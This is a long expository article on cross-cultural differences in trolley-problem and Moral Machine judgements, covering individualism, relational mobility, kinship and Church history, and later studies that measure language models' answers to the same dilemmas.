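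Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their account rests on two assumptions. The first is that endorsing sacrifice makes a bad impression in low-mobility societies too, although the trust experiments took place only in Western, high-mobility societies. The second is that people have less to lose from unpopular opinions where relationships are easy to replace. The opposite is also plausible, since people who must constantly compete for partners might be more anxious to seem trustworthy. The positive correlations fit the second assumption better than its opposite, but the study did not measure reputation directly in any of the 42 countries.

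The experiment by Jiang and Harvey comes a little closer to one. Before rating how likely they would be to act, participants estimated how many people out of 100 would find the action morally acceptable. English and Chinese participants gave similar estimates, but the Chinese were less willing to act themselves. Jiang and Harvey suggest that the Chinese gave more weight to the people who would disapprove. This fits the reputation account, as does the earlier finding that Chinese participants felt they had no right to intervene. But Jiang and Harvey didn't measure how much anyone cared about disapproval, and they call the idea speculative. The Chinese participants might equally have had a stronger personal objection to killing.

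Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the 42-country study, said in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to draw a clear causal link between moral choices and the ease of forming relationships. An experiment on trust in Japan or China would be a good first test. If people there didn't think less of those who endorse sacrifice, the reputation account would lose its main support.

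### A direct test of collectivism

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) looked directly for the link with collectivism in a large replication, *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*. They recruited 27,502 people through 140 laboratories in 45 countries. They registered their main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, which limits the scope for picking the analysis with the most striking result. Each participant rated a trolley problem, and then a similar problem about a speedboat and drowning swimmers, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable).

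The study mainly aimed to repeat American experiments on why people object to Footbridge. One comparison used two versions of the dilemma. In one, a bystander could flip a switch to drop a man through a trapdoor, and in the other, the bystander could push him off the bridge with a pole. His death stopped the trolley in both, so only the use of force differed. Participants found pushing less acceptable in all three Moral Machine clusters. After the planned exclusions, the difference was 0.59 points in the Western cluster, 0.85 in the Eastern and 1.10 in the Southern.

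The researchers expected people in collectivist countries to feel more guilt, shame and concern for the victim, and so to be less willing to accept sacrifice overall. They also predicted that these people would object especially strongly when the act combined force with an intention to use the victim's death.

To test such predictions, Bago and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit an effect than no effect. A factor of 1 means the data fit both equally well. They counted a factor above 10 as strong evidence for an effect and one below 0.1 as strong evidence against it. For the prediction about force and intention, the factors in the registered analyses ranged from 0.66 to 2.17, so there was no strong evidence either way. When the researchers later included everyone they had excluded, the factor for the speedboat problem rose to 5.1, still below their threshold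 for strong evidence.

The analysis of overall acceptance, the question closest to the individualism finding, was not part of the registered plan. The supplement to *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* gives Bayes factors between 0.23 and 0.72 for country-level collectivism, so the data slightly favour no link, by about four to one at most. The estimates all pointed in the predicted direction, with lower acceptance in more collectivist countries, but they were too uncertain to provide much evidence of a link.

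The measure of collectivism may also have hidden a real link. Bago and colleagues used each country's cultural distance from the United States on questions about collectivism. This distance doesn't show whether a country is more or less collectivist than the United States. Britain and China both score 0.075, even though Britain is only two points from the United States on Hofstede's scale. This makes the measure poorly suited to finding a difference between individualist and collectivist countries.

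Exclusions weakened the test further. The researchers dropped 80.6 per cent of participants from the main analysis, most often because they already knew this kind of dilemma. In the experiment on force and intention, this left 323 people in the Eastern cluster for the trolley problem, although they had planned for 1,800.

Other multi-country studies have had similar problems. Klein and colleagues found little difference between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples across the experiments they repeated. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues question that comparison's method in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (2024). Simulations in *A Problem in Theory and More*, a re-analysis of the same data, indicate that a study of this design would usually miss cultural influences even if they existed.

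### Competitive people and collectivist people

Bago and colleagues found much clearer results when they used each participant's answers to a questionnaire on individualism and collectivism. People who scored high on competitive individualism, measured by agreement with statements such as "Winning is everything", were more accepting of sacrificing one person to save others. The evidence for this was very strong in both the trolley and the speedboat problems. Self-reliance, which is closer to Hofstede's idea of individualism, was strongly linked to accepting the sacrifice in only one of four analyses.

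Collectivist attitudes had little or no link with acceptance. For enjoying cooperation and caring about co-workers, the evidence against a link was strong by the study's own threshold, and for duty to family and group it was nearly as strong. Countries need not follow the same pattern, as Hofstede's warning implies, but these results don't support the idea that collectivist values themselves make people refuse.

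They also fit badly with the explanation offered for the car dilemmas, that individualists prize the distinctive value of each person, since agreeing that winning is everything is hardly a sign of that. Another questionnaire in the study suggests that most people who would push the man off the bridge don't care unusually deeply about the five. Acceptance of sacrifice correlated at 0.40 to 0.45 with a general willingness to harm some people to help others, but only at 0.05 to 0.20 with impartial concern for everyone's welfare.

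### How far the individualism finding carries over

The individualism finding holds only partly in trolley problems. Americans and Britons are more willing than Chinese people to act in Switch, as the finding would predict. But the evidence on Russians is inconsistent, and the 45-country study found no clear link between a country's collectivism and its people's acceptance of sacrifice, though its measure was too poor to rule one out. Relational mobility has a better-supported link with trolley answers across countries, although most of the support comes from six Asian countries.

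Relational mobility doesn't necessarily replace individualism as an explanation of responses to the car dilemmas. The reputation account depends on people distrusting someone who is willing to kill. In the car dilemmas, respondents can save the larger group without using anyone as a means to save the rest, and often without making the car swerve, so that choice should damage their reputation less. Individualism may therefore be associated with greater concern for numbers when deaths are unavoidable, and relational mobility with greater willingness to kill to save more people. The evidence so far links individualism to sparing more people in the car dilemmas, but it doesn't support the broader claim that people in individualist countries are more willing to sacrifice one person for many.

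## Institutions, family structure and the problem of cause

Individualist values may lead people to spare the larger group, or something else may cause both the values and the preference. Researchers have looked for a common cause in family structure and state institutions. People who depend on large kin groups may learn to put relatives first and feel weaker duties to strangers. People who live under fair courts and honest officials may come to expect the same rules for everyone.

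### The medieval Church and the extended family

The best-known historical account begins with medieval marriage rules. *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) argues that clans and extended families organised life in most farming societies, and that cousin marriage bound these groups more tightly. In such groups, people did well by conforming, obeying their elders and staying loyal, and they had little reason to trust outsiders.

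The Western Church, the branch of Christianity that became the Roman Catholic Church, undermined these groups in Europe. From about 500 it forbade more and more marriages between relatives, and early in the second millennium the ban reached sixth cousins. It also prohibited polygamy and legal adoption, so many lineages died out for lack of an heir, and it often required newly married couples to set up their own households. By 1500 much of Europe lived in small families headed by one couple. Schulz and colleagues think people's psychology adapted to this world, in which they had to deal with strangers. The Eastern Church, which became the Orthodox Church, adopted some of the same rules but never the broad ban on cousin marriage, so it is a useful comparison.

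To test the account, Schulz and colleagues counted the centuries that each country's population had spent under either Church before 1500. They adjusted the count for later migration, so Australians, for example, inherit much of their exposure from Europe. They measured kinship with an index of five customs, including cousin marriage, polygamy and clan organisation. Anthropologists had recorded these customs in 1,291 societies, on average around 1900. Schulz and colleagues also collected twentieth-century rates of cousin marriage. They compared these figures with 24 psychological measures, including survey answers and the unpaid parking tickets of United Nations diplomats. The table gives the rank correlations across countries for six of the measures.

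| Measure | Centuries under the Western Church | Rate of cousin marriage |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism (Hofstede's score) | 0.61 | −0.47 |
| Trust in outsiders relative to family, friends and neighbours | 0.57 | −0.51 |
| Nepotism among senior executives | −0.43 | 0.51 |
| Willingness to lie in court for a friend | −0.69 | 0.63 |
| Share of dishonest-looking claims in a dice game | −0.69 | 0.61 |
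| Importance of behaving properly | 0.01 | −0.06 |

The importance of proper behaviour was the only measure with no sign of a link. With controls for four geographic features, such as latitude and farmland quality, the links with the Western Church mostly remained, but those with the Eastern Church disappeared. An extra 500 years under the Western Church was associated with about 0.9 standard deviations more trust in outsiders.

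The question about lying in court is the closest of these measures to the car dilemmas. A friend's reckless driving has killed a pedestrian, and respondents say whether they would lie to protect the friend. But the Moral Machine included no friends of the respondent, and none of the 24 measures concerns saving more lives rather than fewer. One could extend the account by supposing that people who apply the same rules to everyone are more inclined to decide by the number of strangers' lives at stake than people whose duties depend on relationships. Schulz and colleagues did not test this idea.

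### Tight kinship and loyalty

In *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, the economist Enke (2019) links kinship more directly to morality. He scored societies from 0 to 1 for kinship tightness, using records of whether people lived in extended families, stayed with parents after marriage, traced descent through lineages and lived in local clans. In his theory, members of tight kin groups cooperate mainly with one another, and loyalty, shame and the threat of revenge sustain that cooperation. People with looser family ties gain more from dealing with strangers, so they rely on rules that apply to everyone, on guilt, and on a willingness to punish people for cheating someone else.

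Records of preindustrial societies fit this theory. Loyalty to the local community was about 1.15 standard deviations higher in societies with the tightest kinship than in those with the loosest. Enke found a similar contrast in modern surveys. People from countries with looser ancestral kinship gave more weight to universal values, such as fairness, relative to communal ones, such as loyalty. Their trust in strangers, foreigners and people of other religions was also closer to their trust in family, neighbours and acquaintances.

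Enke links tight kinship to places suited to malaria and tsetse flies, perhaps because the risk of catching disease while traveling kept people close to home. This explanation does not depend on the Church, so family structure could influence morality even if Schulz and colleagues are wrong about medieval Europe.

Moral universalism is economists' term for the tendency to treat strangers like members of one's own group. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) measured it in representative samples totalling 64,000 people in 60 countries. Participants made hypothetical decisions about dividing money, and those who gave a stranger as much as they gave a member of their own group counted as universalists. Universalism varied widely both between and within countries. People in more universalist countries extended trust further beyond their own circles.

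Universalism is arguably more relevant to the car dilemmas than individualism, since a self-reliant person may care little about strangers. But it doesn't determine how someone will choose. A person who would give every coin to a cousin might still save five strangers over one, because none of the six has a special claim on their help.

### Corruption and honesty

Universalism may also depend on how a country is governed. In a 2022 version of their paper, Cappelen and colleagues reported tentative evidence that experience of democracy makes people more universalist. Gächter and Schulz (2016) provide more evidence on institutions in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, which describes an experiment on cheating in 23 countries.

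The University of Nottingham's *Society can have a strong influence on how honest we are* describes an experiment in which each participant sat alone in a booth, rolled a die twice and reported the first number. The reported number determined the payment, and nobody could check it. If everyone in a large group reported honestly, each number would appear about equally often, so researchers can tell how much the group lied from the excess of higher-paying numbers, but they can't identify the liars.

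The researchers compared these reports with an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud in 2003. Participants were more honest in countries where such violations were less common. Gächter and Schulz point out that the 2,568 participants were students who had been too young in 2003 to influence the index, so their own dishonesty cannot have caused the corruption. Their parents' dishonesty might have, because a family that sees little wrong with cheating the state can add to corruption and also raise children who lie about die rolls.

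Kinship could also explain both. Results from the same kind of dice game in 23 countries, shown in the table above, are linked to Church exposure and cousin marriage. The game therefore supports the institutional and family explanations about equally, and 23 countries are too few to separate them. Gächter and Schulz suggest that institutions and values evolve together. The same ambiguity affects the links that Awad and colleagues found between a country's rule of law or inequality and its choices in the car dilemmas.

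### Related countries are not independent evidence

Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States all have high individualism scores, and all four got their main language and much of their law from British settlers. If something else in this inheritance, such as a Protestant idea of duty, made people prefer to spare the larger group, individualism and this preference would occur together in four countries even though the combination arose only once. A correlation that counts them as four separate cases exaggerates the evidence. Neighbouring countries pose a similar problem because they share climates and borrow ideas from one another.

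Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated data for 236 nations to find out how serious the problem is. In these data, two characteristics had no effect on each other, but nearby or culturally related nations tended to be alike. A standard test should find a false link in about 5 per cent of such data sets. It found one in up to 77 per cent when nearby nations were very similar, and in 36 per cent when nations with related languages were very similar.

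Common remedies helped less than researchers have assumed. Comparing nations only with others on the same continent still gave false links in 35 per cent of the data sets with strong similarity between neighbours. The best correction for shared ancestry measured how closely each pair of nations' languages are related, and used a statistical model that allowed for more similar values in more closely related nations. This removed the excess of false links and still detected a strong true correlation, of 0.5, at least 80 per cent of the time.

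The correction matters for individualism. Claessens and colleagues found strong evidence that countries with related languages have similar individualism scores, though the evidence for an additional effect of distance was inconclusive. They reanalysed 12 published correlations, six on economic development and six on cultural values. After the corrections, six of the 12 were compatible with no link, including two of the six on values.

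The 12 did not include the correlation of 0.50 between individualism and sparing more. A rough calculation suggests that the correction could matter a lot. If the 87 countries were independent, the 95 per cent interval around 0.50 would run from about 0.32 to 0.64. If they contained only as much information as 15 independent countries, it would run from just below 0 to about 0.81. The figure of 15 is invented, but 87 countries that are not independent can provide much less evidence than their number suggests.

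Passmore and Watts, in *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, reproduced Schulz and colleagues' finding that each century under the Western Church is associated with a fall of about 0.23 standard deviations in the kinship index. When they accounted for how countries' languages are related, the fall shrank to 0.06, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.01 to 0.10. Schulz and colleagues had tried to correct for relatedness by making comparisons within continents and adjusting margins of error, but both methods did poorly in later simulations.

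The smaller figure may be too low, however. The Church spread among peoples who already spoke related languages, so adjusting for everything those peoples share can also remove some of the Church's real effect. The reanalysis also tests only the first step of the account, whether the Church affected kinship, and not whether kinship affects psychology.

Passmore and Watts also question the direction of causation. Family ties in Europe may already have been weakening when the Church wrote its marriage rules, and rulers of societies with weak kin groups may have been more willing to enforce them. The measure of exposure can't rule out either possibility, because it counts only the years in which a country's leaders had adopted the rules.

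Henrich, a co-author of the original study, responded with evidence that Europeans had strong kin groups before Christianity. In *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data* (2022), he cites ancient DNA from communities in which women moved to their husbands' homes and some men had several wives, as well as records of frequent cousin marriage in Roman Anatolia. If he is right, the Church could have broken up these kin groups, but the evidence doesn't establish that its rules did so, rather than trade or the growth of towns.

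### From countries to people

A small hypothetical example illustrates Hofstede's warning about applying country scores to people. Three countries have three respondents each. Each respondent has an individualism score from 1 to 9 and faces ten dilemmas between a larger and a smaller group.

| Country | Respondents' individualism scores | Times each spared the larger group | Country averages |
|---|---|---|---|
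| A | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 6, 5 | 2 and 6 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 8, 7, 6 | 5 and 7 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 | 8 and 8 |

The country averages are perfectly correlated, rising from 2 and 6 in country A to 8 and 8 in country C. Within each country the pattern reverses, and the most individualist person spares the larger group least often. This could happen if schools in country C taught everyone to think about numbers, while individualism itself made people slightly less concerned about them. Inferring from the averages that individualists care more about numbers would be an ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a pattern between groups holds between their members.

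Bago and colleagues found little or no link between a person's collectivist attitudes and their acceptance of sacrifice in trolley problems. Likewise, a language model might give individualist answers to a survey without strongly preferring to spare more people, or have that preference without giving such answers.

### Old scores and the case of Japan

The correlation also depends on how well Hofstede's scores measure individualism. IBM's staff answered his questions about half a century before people played the Moral Machine, and in between South Korea became rich and the Soviet Union collapsed. The old scores are still useful if countries have kept roughly the same order, as they tend to on the Inglehart–Welzel map, but the scores will be misleading for any country that has changed faster than others.

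Newer individualism scores rank countries quite differently. Hofstede gave the United States 91 and Japan 46. The consultancy that replaced his scores in 2023 gives the United States 60 and Japan 62, so the standard example of an individualist country now ranks just below a standard example of a collectivist one. The scores may differ because Japan changed, because the questions were different, or because IBM's employees in the 1960s were unusual.

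Japan fits the individualism explanation poorly with either score. Its respondents ranked near the bottom for sparing the greater number, although Hofstede places the country around the middle of his scale. The mismatch is much larger with the newer score. Relational mobility, which tends to be low in East Asia, fits the Japanese answers better. One country can't overturn a correlation across 87, but the exception matters because researchers often use Japan to represent collectivism.

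Random errors in the scores, such as those from small samples, would usually weaken the correlation, but other errors could inflate it. If IBM's questions about free time and challenging work partly measured how comfortably people lived, Hofstede's scores would partly measure wealth, and wealth could explain their correlation with sparing more lives. This is slightly less of a concern for the Church study's own findings, because a survey question about the importance of being creative and doing things one's own way correlates with Church exposure at 0.63, almost the same correlation as for Hofstede's score.

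### Comparisons within countries and among migrants

The most convincing studies compare people who live under the same government. National wealth, courts and schools might explain a difference between Sweden and Pakistan, but not one between two regions of the same country.

Schulz and colleagues compared people within 36 European countries, using the date the Western Church reached each of 440 regions. An additional thousand years of exposure was associated with an increase of about a tenth of a standard deviation in individualism and a slightly larger increase in trust in other people. The links remained when the researchers controlled for people's religion and looked only at formerly socialist countries. A tenth of a standard deviation is small. If two regions differ by that much, about 54 per cent of people in the more individualist region score above the other region's average, compared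 with 50 per cent if the regions did not differ.

The results for cousin marriage are less consistent. In regions of Italy, Spain, France and Turkey where cousin marriage was more common, people trusted others less and conformed more, and most of these links held when comparing regions within the same country. None of the nine estimates for individualism was statistically significant. The evidence that family structure affects individualism is therefore weaker here than the evidence that it affects how people deal with strangers.

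In Italian records, a doubling of a province's rate of cousin marriage was associated with about eight fewer bags of donated blood per 1,000 people, against an average of 28. In provinces with the most cousin marriage, fewer than 30 per cent of people used cheques, which require some trust in banks and strangers, compared with more than 60 per cent where cousin marriage was almost unknown. The link with blood donation held after the researchers controlled for the old borders of the kingdoms of Naples and Sicily, so it was not just a difference between north and south.

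Studying children of immigrants is another way to hold institutions constant. A woman born in Germany to a Turkish mother and one born there to a Spanish mother grow up under the same laws, so differences between them are more likely to come from their families. Among more than 13,000 such people across Europe, an extra thousand years of Western Church exposure in the mother's country was associated with individualism about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. Schulz and colleagues also compared families from the same country but different ethnic groups, and again found that people whose ancestors had tighter kinship were less individualist and more conformist.

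In the same data, the estimated effect of the Eastern Church on individualism, conformity and trust was at least as large as that of the Western Church. This fits the account badly, because the Eastern Church never imposed the broad ban on cousin marriage. The data on children of immigrants are therefore better evidence that families transmit these traits than that the Western Church's rules created them.

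Enke's results on trust also hold within countries, but the effects are smaller. Moving from the loosest to the tightest kinship widened the gap between trust in one's own circle and trust in outsiders by more than a standard deviation across countries, but by only 0.17 to 0.40 standard deviations across ethnic groups in the same country. Enke attributes part of this drop to individual answers varying much more than national averages, which makes the same difference smaller when measured in standard deviations.

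Migrants are not a random sample of the people in their home countries, and they may pass on religion, schooling or memories of poverty along with family customs. Schulz and colleagues controlled for several of these influences but acknowledge that, without "a decisive natural experiment in history", cause is hard to establish. The design also can't measure the effect of institutions, because it holds them constant. To measure that effect, researchers would need to follow people's moral judgements before and after a country reformed its courts, or compare similar people on either side of a new border.

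Neither Enke nor Schulz and colleagues asked anyone to choose between one life and five. Giving the car dilemmas to the children of immigrants would test the individualism explanation much more directly. If those whose families came from individualist countries spared the larger group more often than those living in the same country whose families came from collectivist ones, present-day laws and national wealth could not easily explain the difference.

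## Language models given the same life-and-death dilemmas

Researchers can describe a Moral Machine dilemma in words, give a language model thousands of variations, and score its answers the same way they score a country's. This lets them test the prediction that a model with individualist preferences will favour the larger group and the young about as strongly as people in individualist countries do.

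### A preference stronger than any country's

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 up to 50,000 dilemmas each, in English. A program built the dilemmas from the Moral Machine website's nine attributes, and the models were asked which of two cases was "better for autonomous driving".

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 all favoured the larger group. GPT-4 had stronger preferences than people do for sparing the larger group, humans over pets, and those who obeyed the law. PaLM 2 slightly favoured the smaller group, but apparently by mistake. When Takemoto asked for its reasons, it often answered that its choice would kill fewer people, although that choice would kill more.

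Takemoto suggests that models trained mostly on Western text may overemphasize individualism and so favour the larger group too strongly. Takemoto thinks this could also explain why most of the models favoured women more strongly than people do. But in the human data, the Southern cluster stands out for sparing women, so that preference is weak evidence of Western influence.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the test to 52 models. Ahmad and Takemoto again blamed Western, individualist training data without testing the idea. GPT-4's AMCE for sparing the larger group was above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. This means GPT-4 spared the larger group in over 95 per cent of the dilemmas, while people did so in about 80 per cent. Nearly all countries score between about 0.4 and 0.6, so GPT-4 exceeded the top of that range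 by more than the range's width.

A model can't get such a result simply by absorbing Western preferences. If it reproduced each population's preferences in proportion to the text that population wrote, its score would be a weighted average of the populations' scores. That average can't be higher than the highest of those scores, even if all the text came from the most individualist country.

Something else must have strengthened the preference. One possibility is that the model always gives the most common answer. Suppose that 79 per cent of Americans and 71 per cent of Japanese people would save the larger group in some dilemma. If one model learned only from these Americans and another only from these Japanese people, and each always gave the most common answer, both would save the larger group every time. Both would have an AMCE of 1, so nobody could tell from it which country's text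 each model had learned from.

An extreme score is weak evidence that GPT-4 resembles Western populations in particular. A country's score averages many people, while a model is a single respondent. Some people in the United States, Japan and many other countries probably save the larger group every time, and GPT-4 could resemble any of them.

The results for age are also hard to explain by absorption. Countries that strongly favour saving the greater number also tend to strongly favour saving the young, but Ahmad and Takemoto found that models often favoured the young less than people do. This can't be explained by models always giving people's most common answer either, since people usually spared the younger group. Developers may have trained the models not to judge people by their age, or the models may follow a rule about numbers that doesn't come from any one culture.

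Models can also give the same answer where people are divided. Some researchers have combined the trolley problems into one dilemma with three choices. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* cites a study in which 27 per cent of bilingual students would push a man to stop the trolley, 34 per cent would flip a switch and 39 per cent would do nothing. ChatGPT-4 and Claude Sonnet both chose the switch, the students' second most common answer.

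Companies have since replaced all the models in the 2023 study. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) covers 75 newer model configurations, 95 per cent of them released in 2024 or 2025. They include versions of GPT, Claude, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek, and range from 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). For each configuration, Takemoto calculated the straight-line distance between its nine AMCEs and those of the worldwide human sample.

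Larger models were closer to people. A model with ten times as many parameters was about 21 per cent closer on average, and at that rate halving the distance takes a thousandfold increase. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones. Release date made no difference after Takemoto allowed for size, although two years is a short time to detect a trend.

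It is unclear from these distances whether larger models have stopped overshooting, because a model with almost no preferences can be as far from people as a model with extreme ones. The distances also can't be used to test the resemblance claim, because Takemoto compared every model with one worldwide average rather than with individual countries or clusters. Takemoto acknowledges that most of the people in that average came from Western countries. The scores of all 75 configurations are public, so researchers could compare them with each country's scores without running a new experiment.

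### Measuring the distance from people

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, made comparisons below the worldwide level. They tested 19 models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2, in 107 languages. They wrote 460 short dilemmas in English, translated them with Google Translate and presented each one with its two options in both orders, which makes 98,440 prompts across all the languages.

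The dilemmas covered six of the website's attributes and left out the crossing signals, the choice between swerving and staying on course, and the distinction between passengers and pedestrians. For each attribute, Jin and colleagues recorded how often a model spared one side, such as the young. A model's answers in one language thus come down to six numbers between 0 and 1, and so do the answers of a human population. The misalignment score is the distance between these two sets of numbers:

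misalignment = √[(h₁ − m₁)² + (h₂ − m₂)² + … + (h₆ − m₆)²]

where h₁ to h₆ are the human shares and m₁ to m₆ the model's. The score is 0 if all six shares match. The highest possible score is √6, or about 2.45, for a model and a population that always make opposite choices.

If the six differences are equal, a score of 0.6 means that the model differs from people by 0.6/√6, or about 0.245, on each attribute. For instance, if people spare the young in 75 per cent of dilemmas, the model might do so in about 50 per cent or in nearly 100 per cent. A model that matched people exactly on five attributes and differed by 0.6 on the sixth would also score 0.6.

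The table shows the calculation for an invented population whose preferences are roughly like those of the worldwide sample. One model always makes the majority's choice, and the other chooses between the two options at random.

| Attribute | Share of people | Majority model | Squared difference | Coin-tossing model | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing humans over pets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.0400 | 0.50 | 0.0900 |
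| Sparing more | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.0625 | 0.50 | 0.0625 |
| Sparing the young | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.0625 | 0.50 | 0.0625 |
| Sparing higher status | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.0900 | 0.50 | 0.0400 |
| Sparing the fit | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.1600 | 0.50 | 0.0100 |
| Sparing women | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.1600 | 0.50 | 0.0100 |
| Sum | | | 0.5750 | | 0.2750 |
| Misalignment (square root of the sum) | | | 0.76 | | 0.52 |

A model that agrees with most people on everything scores worse (higher) than one with no preferences. Only three of the 19 models scored below 0.6 (Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B), so answering by coin toss would have scored better than most of them. A low score can therefore mean either that a model shares people's preferences or that its answers are inconsistent.

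In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) found that three models, two MPT and one Falcon, showed no significant preferences and seemed to choose at random. On a similar measure, their typical distance from people was 0.32 to 0.34, smaller than the 0.37 and 0.39 of two models with mild preferences.

The misalignment score is also too coarse to identify a culture. Almost all countries are within about ten percentage points of one another in their preference for sparing more lives, while a model with a score of 0.6 is typically about 25 points away from people on each attribute. Being slightly closer to Americans than to Japanese people would mean little for a model so far from both.

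GPT-4o Mini had the worst score because its answers were nearly all-or-nothing. For example, it spared humans over pets every time. This may be partly due to temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. Jin and colleagues set it to zero, so the models always produced the most probable word. A model that gave "the boy" a probability of 60 per cent and "the elderly man" 40 per cent would then save the boy every time.

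Jin and colleagues' results on age conflict with those of Ahmad and Takemoto. The three models with the worst misalignment scores favoured the young more strongly than people do, and across all the models a stronger preference for the young correlated with a worse score (0.69). The correlation for number was only 0.30. The design of the dilemmas may explain the conflict. The groups in one of Jin and colleagues' age dilemmas differ only in age, so even a slight preference can decide every choice. In Ahmad and Takemoto's dilemmas, one group may also be crossing on red or sitting in the car, so other differences can affect the choice.

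### How the question changes the answer

Vida and colleagues' results seem to contradict all of this. They gave models 6,500 dilemmas in each of the website's ten languages. Three of the four models with measurable preferences (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B) favoured the smaller group. Llama 3 70B, which had the clearest preferences, also favoured pets over humans, low-status people over high-status people, and passengers over pedestrians. Vida and colleagues call some of this behaviour immoral.

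It is more likely that Llama 3 70B misunderstood the question. In the prompt, the model was a self-driving car that had to choose between two scenarios, each describing who would die. If it took this as choosing whom to save, its answers would be the opposite of its preferences. All four of its clear preferences are the reverse of people's, which is consistent with such a mistake. It was also one of the three models closest to human preferences in Jin and colleagues' study, which asked whom the car should save. Vida and colleagues suggest that their results for GPT-3.5 differ from Takemoto's because Takemoto asked which case was "better", but they did not test different wordings.

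In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that trivial changes to the prompt can greatly affect a model's answers. They first repeated Takemoto's experiment with Llama 2 and got almost identical results. When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the model chose (B) almost every time it gave a valid answer, and nearly all its measured preferences reversed. Swapping the labels also changed the results considerably.

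The labels could affect the preferences because a flaw in how Takemoto generated the dilemmas left attributes unevenly distributed between the two cases. For example, if the larger group died more often in Case 1 than in Case 2, a model that tended to answer "Case 2" would seem to prefer saving the larger group. When Oh and Demberg balanced the dilemmas, some models showed no significant preference on several attributes. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements "cannot be upheld".

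That conclusion is probably too sweeping for the preference for sparing more people. A habit of choosing one label could not easily produce GPT-4's AMCE above 0.9, because the larger group would need to have that label in nearly every dilemma. The habit is a more serious problem for weak preferences and for small, old models such as Llama 2. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting the options in both orders, but a model that always chose the first option would then spare each side half the time and get the same flattering score as the coin-tossing model in the table.

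Jin and colleagues also rephrased their dilemmas five ways for two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. In 76 per cent of cases, the models gave the same answer to at least four of the five versions. This is moderately consistent, but countries differ by only a few percentage points on sparing more lives, and variation from wording could easily hide differences that small.

Refusals make the results harder to interpret, because researchers can only score the answers they get. In Takemoto's 2023 study, the smallest Llama 2 model gave a valid answer to about 80 per cent of the dilemmas, while the next larger version answered almost none. In a study by Vida and colleagues, every Llama 2 model refused to answer any of the dilemmas. Jin and colleagues found that newer models usually answered questions about numbers of lives and about humans and pets but avoided those about men and women. The scores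 for sparing more lives are therefore based on a fuller set of answers than some of the other scores.

A refusal may also be a more accurate record of how a model handles a dilemma than a forced choice, which may measure only what the model does when it has no alternative. When Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment, most did so for nearly every attribute. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes a comparable test in which six models, including Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, could pass a Moral Machine decision on instead of making it themselves. They passed it on in 68 to 100 per cent of cases.

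### Whether answers follow the speakers of a language

According to the variation claim, a model should favour the larger group less strongly in Japanese than in English, because Japanese people favour it less strongly than English speakers do. Vida and colleagues expected something similar, since the models had learned Japanese from text by Japanese speakers. They assigned their ten languages to the Moral Machine's three clusters: Western (English, French, German, Portuguese and Russian), Eastern (Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean) and Southern (Spanish).

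All the models with measurable preferences answered differently in different languages, but none reproduced the human clusters. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro came closest to people overall. It gave somewhat more weight to numbers and to youth in the Western languages than in the Eastern ones, as people do. But it had no significant overall preference on either attribute, and its results for age were especially uncertain.

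The two Llama 3 models did the opposite, giving more weight to numbers and youth in the Eastern languages. But if they misread the instruction, that difference should be reversed as well, which would make it match the human pattern. Poorer performance in the Eastern languages could also produce that pattern, because more random answers pull every preference towards zero. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

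Jin and colleagues also found large differences between languages. Each model's results varied across languages with a standard deviation of about 15 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures combine six attributes, so they aren't directly comparable with the human range of about ten points on sparing more lives, but they suggest that changing the language affects models more than culture affects people.

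The differences between languages don't follow culture in any obvious way. When Jin and colleagues grouped languages by how Llama 3.1 70B answered in them, English fell into the same group as Finnish and Chinese, even though Americans rank far above Chinese people in their preference for sparing more lives. German was grouped with Italian and Ukrainian. Georgian and Filipino shared a group because the model's answers favored animals more in those languages than in others, which theories of individualism would not predict.

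Llama 3.1 70B was also closer to human preferences in Chinese (misalignment score 0.38) than in English (0.58). *Multilingual Trolley Problems for Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, reported that models matched people better in languages such as English and Korean. Most models in the final set showed no significant link between the number of people who speak a language and how closely the model matched their preferences. The differences therefore aren't simply due to models having more information about the speakers of widely used languages.

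Machine translation could hide a real link with culture. Jin and colleagues asked online raters to check the translations in 44 languages, but a slightly odd phrase in Kazakh or Uyghur could still shift a model's answers, since changing a label can do so in English. Vida and colleagues used the website's own translations and had native speakers translate their instructions, but 38 per cent of their Arabic sessions failed because of refusals or unusable answers, compared with 1 per cent in English.

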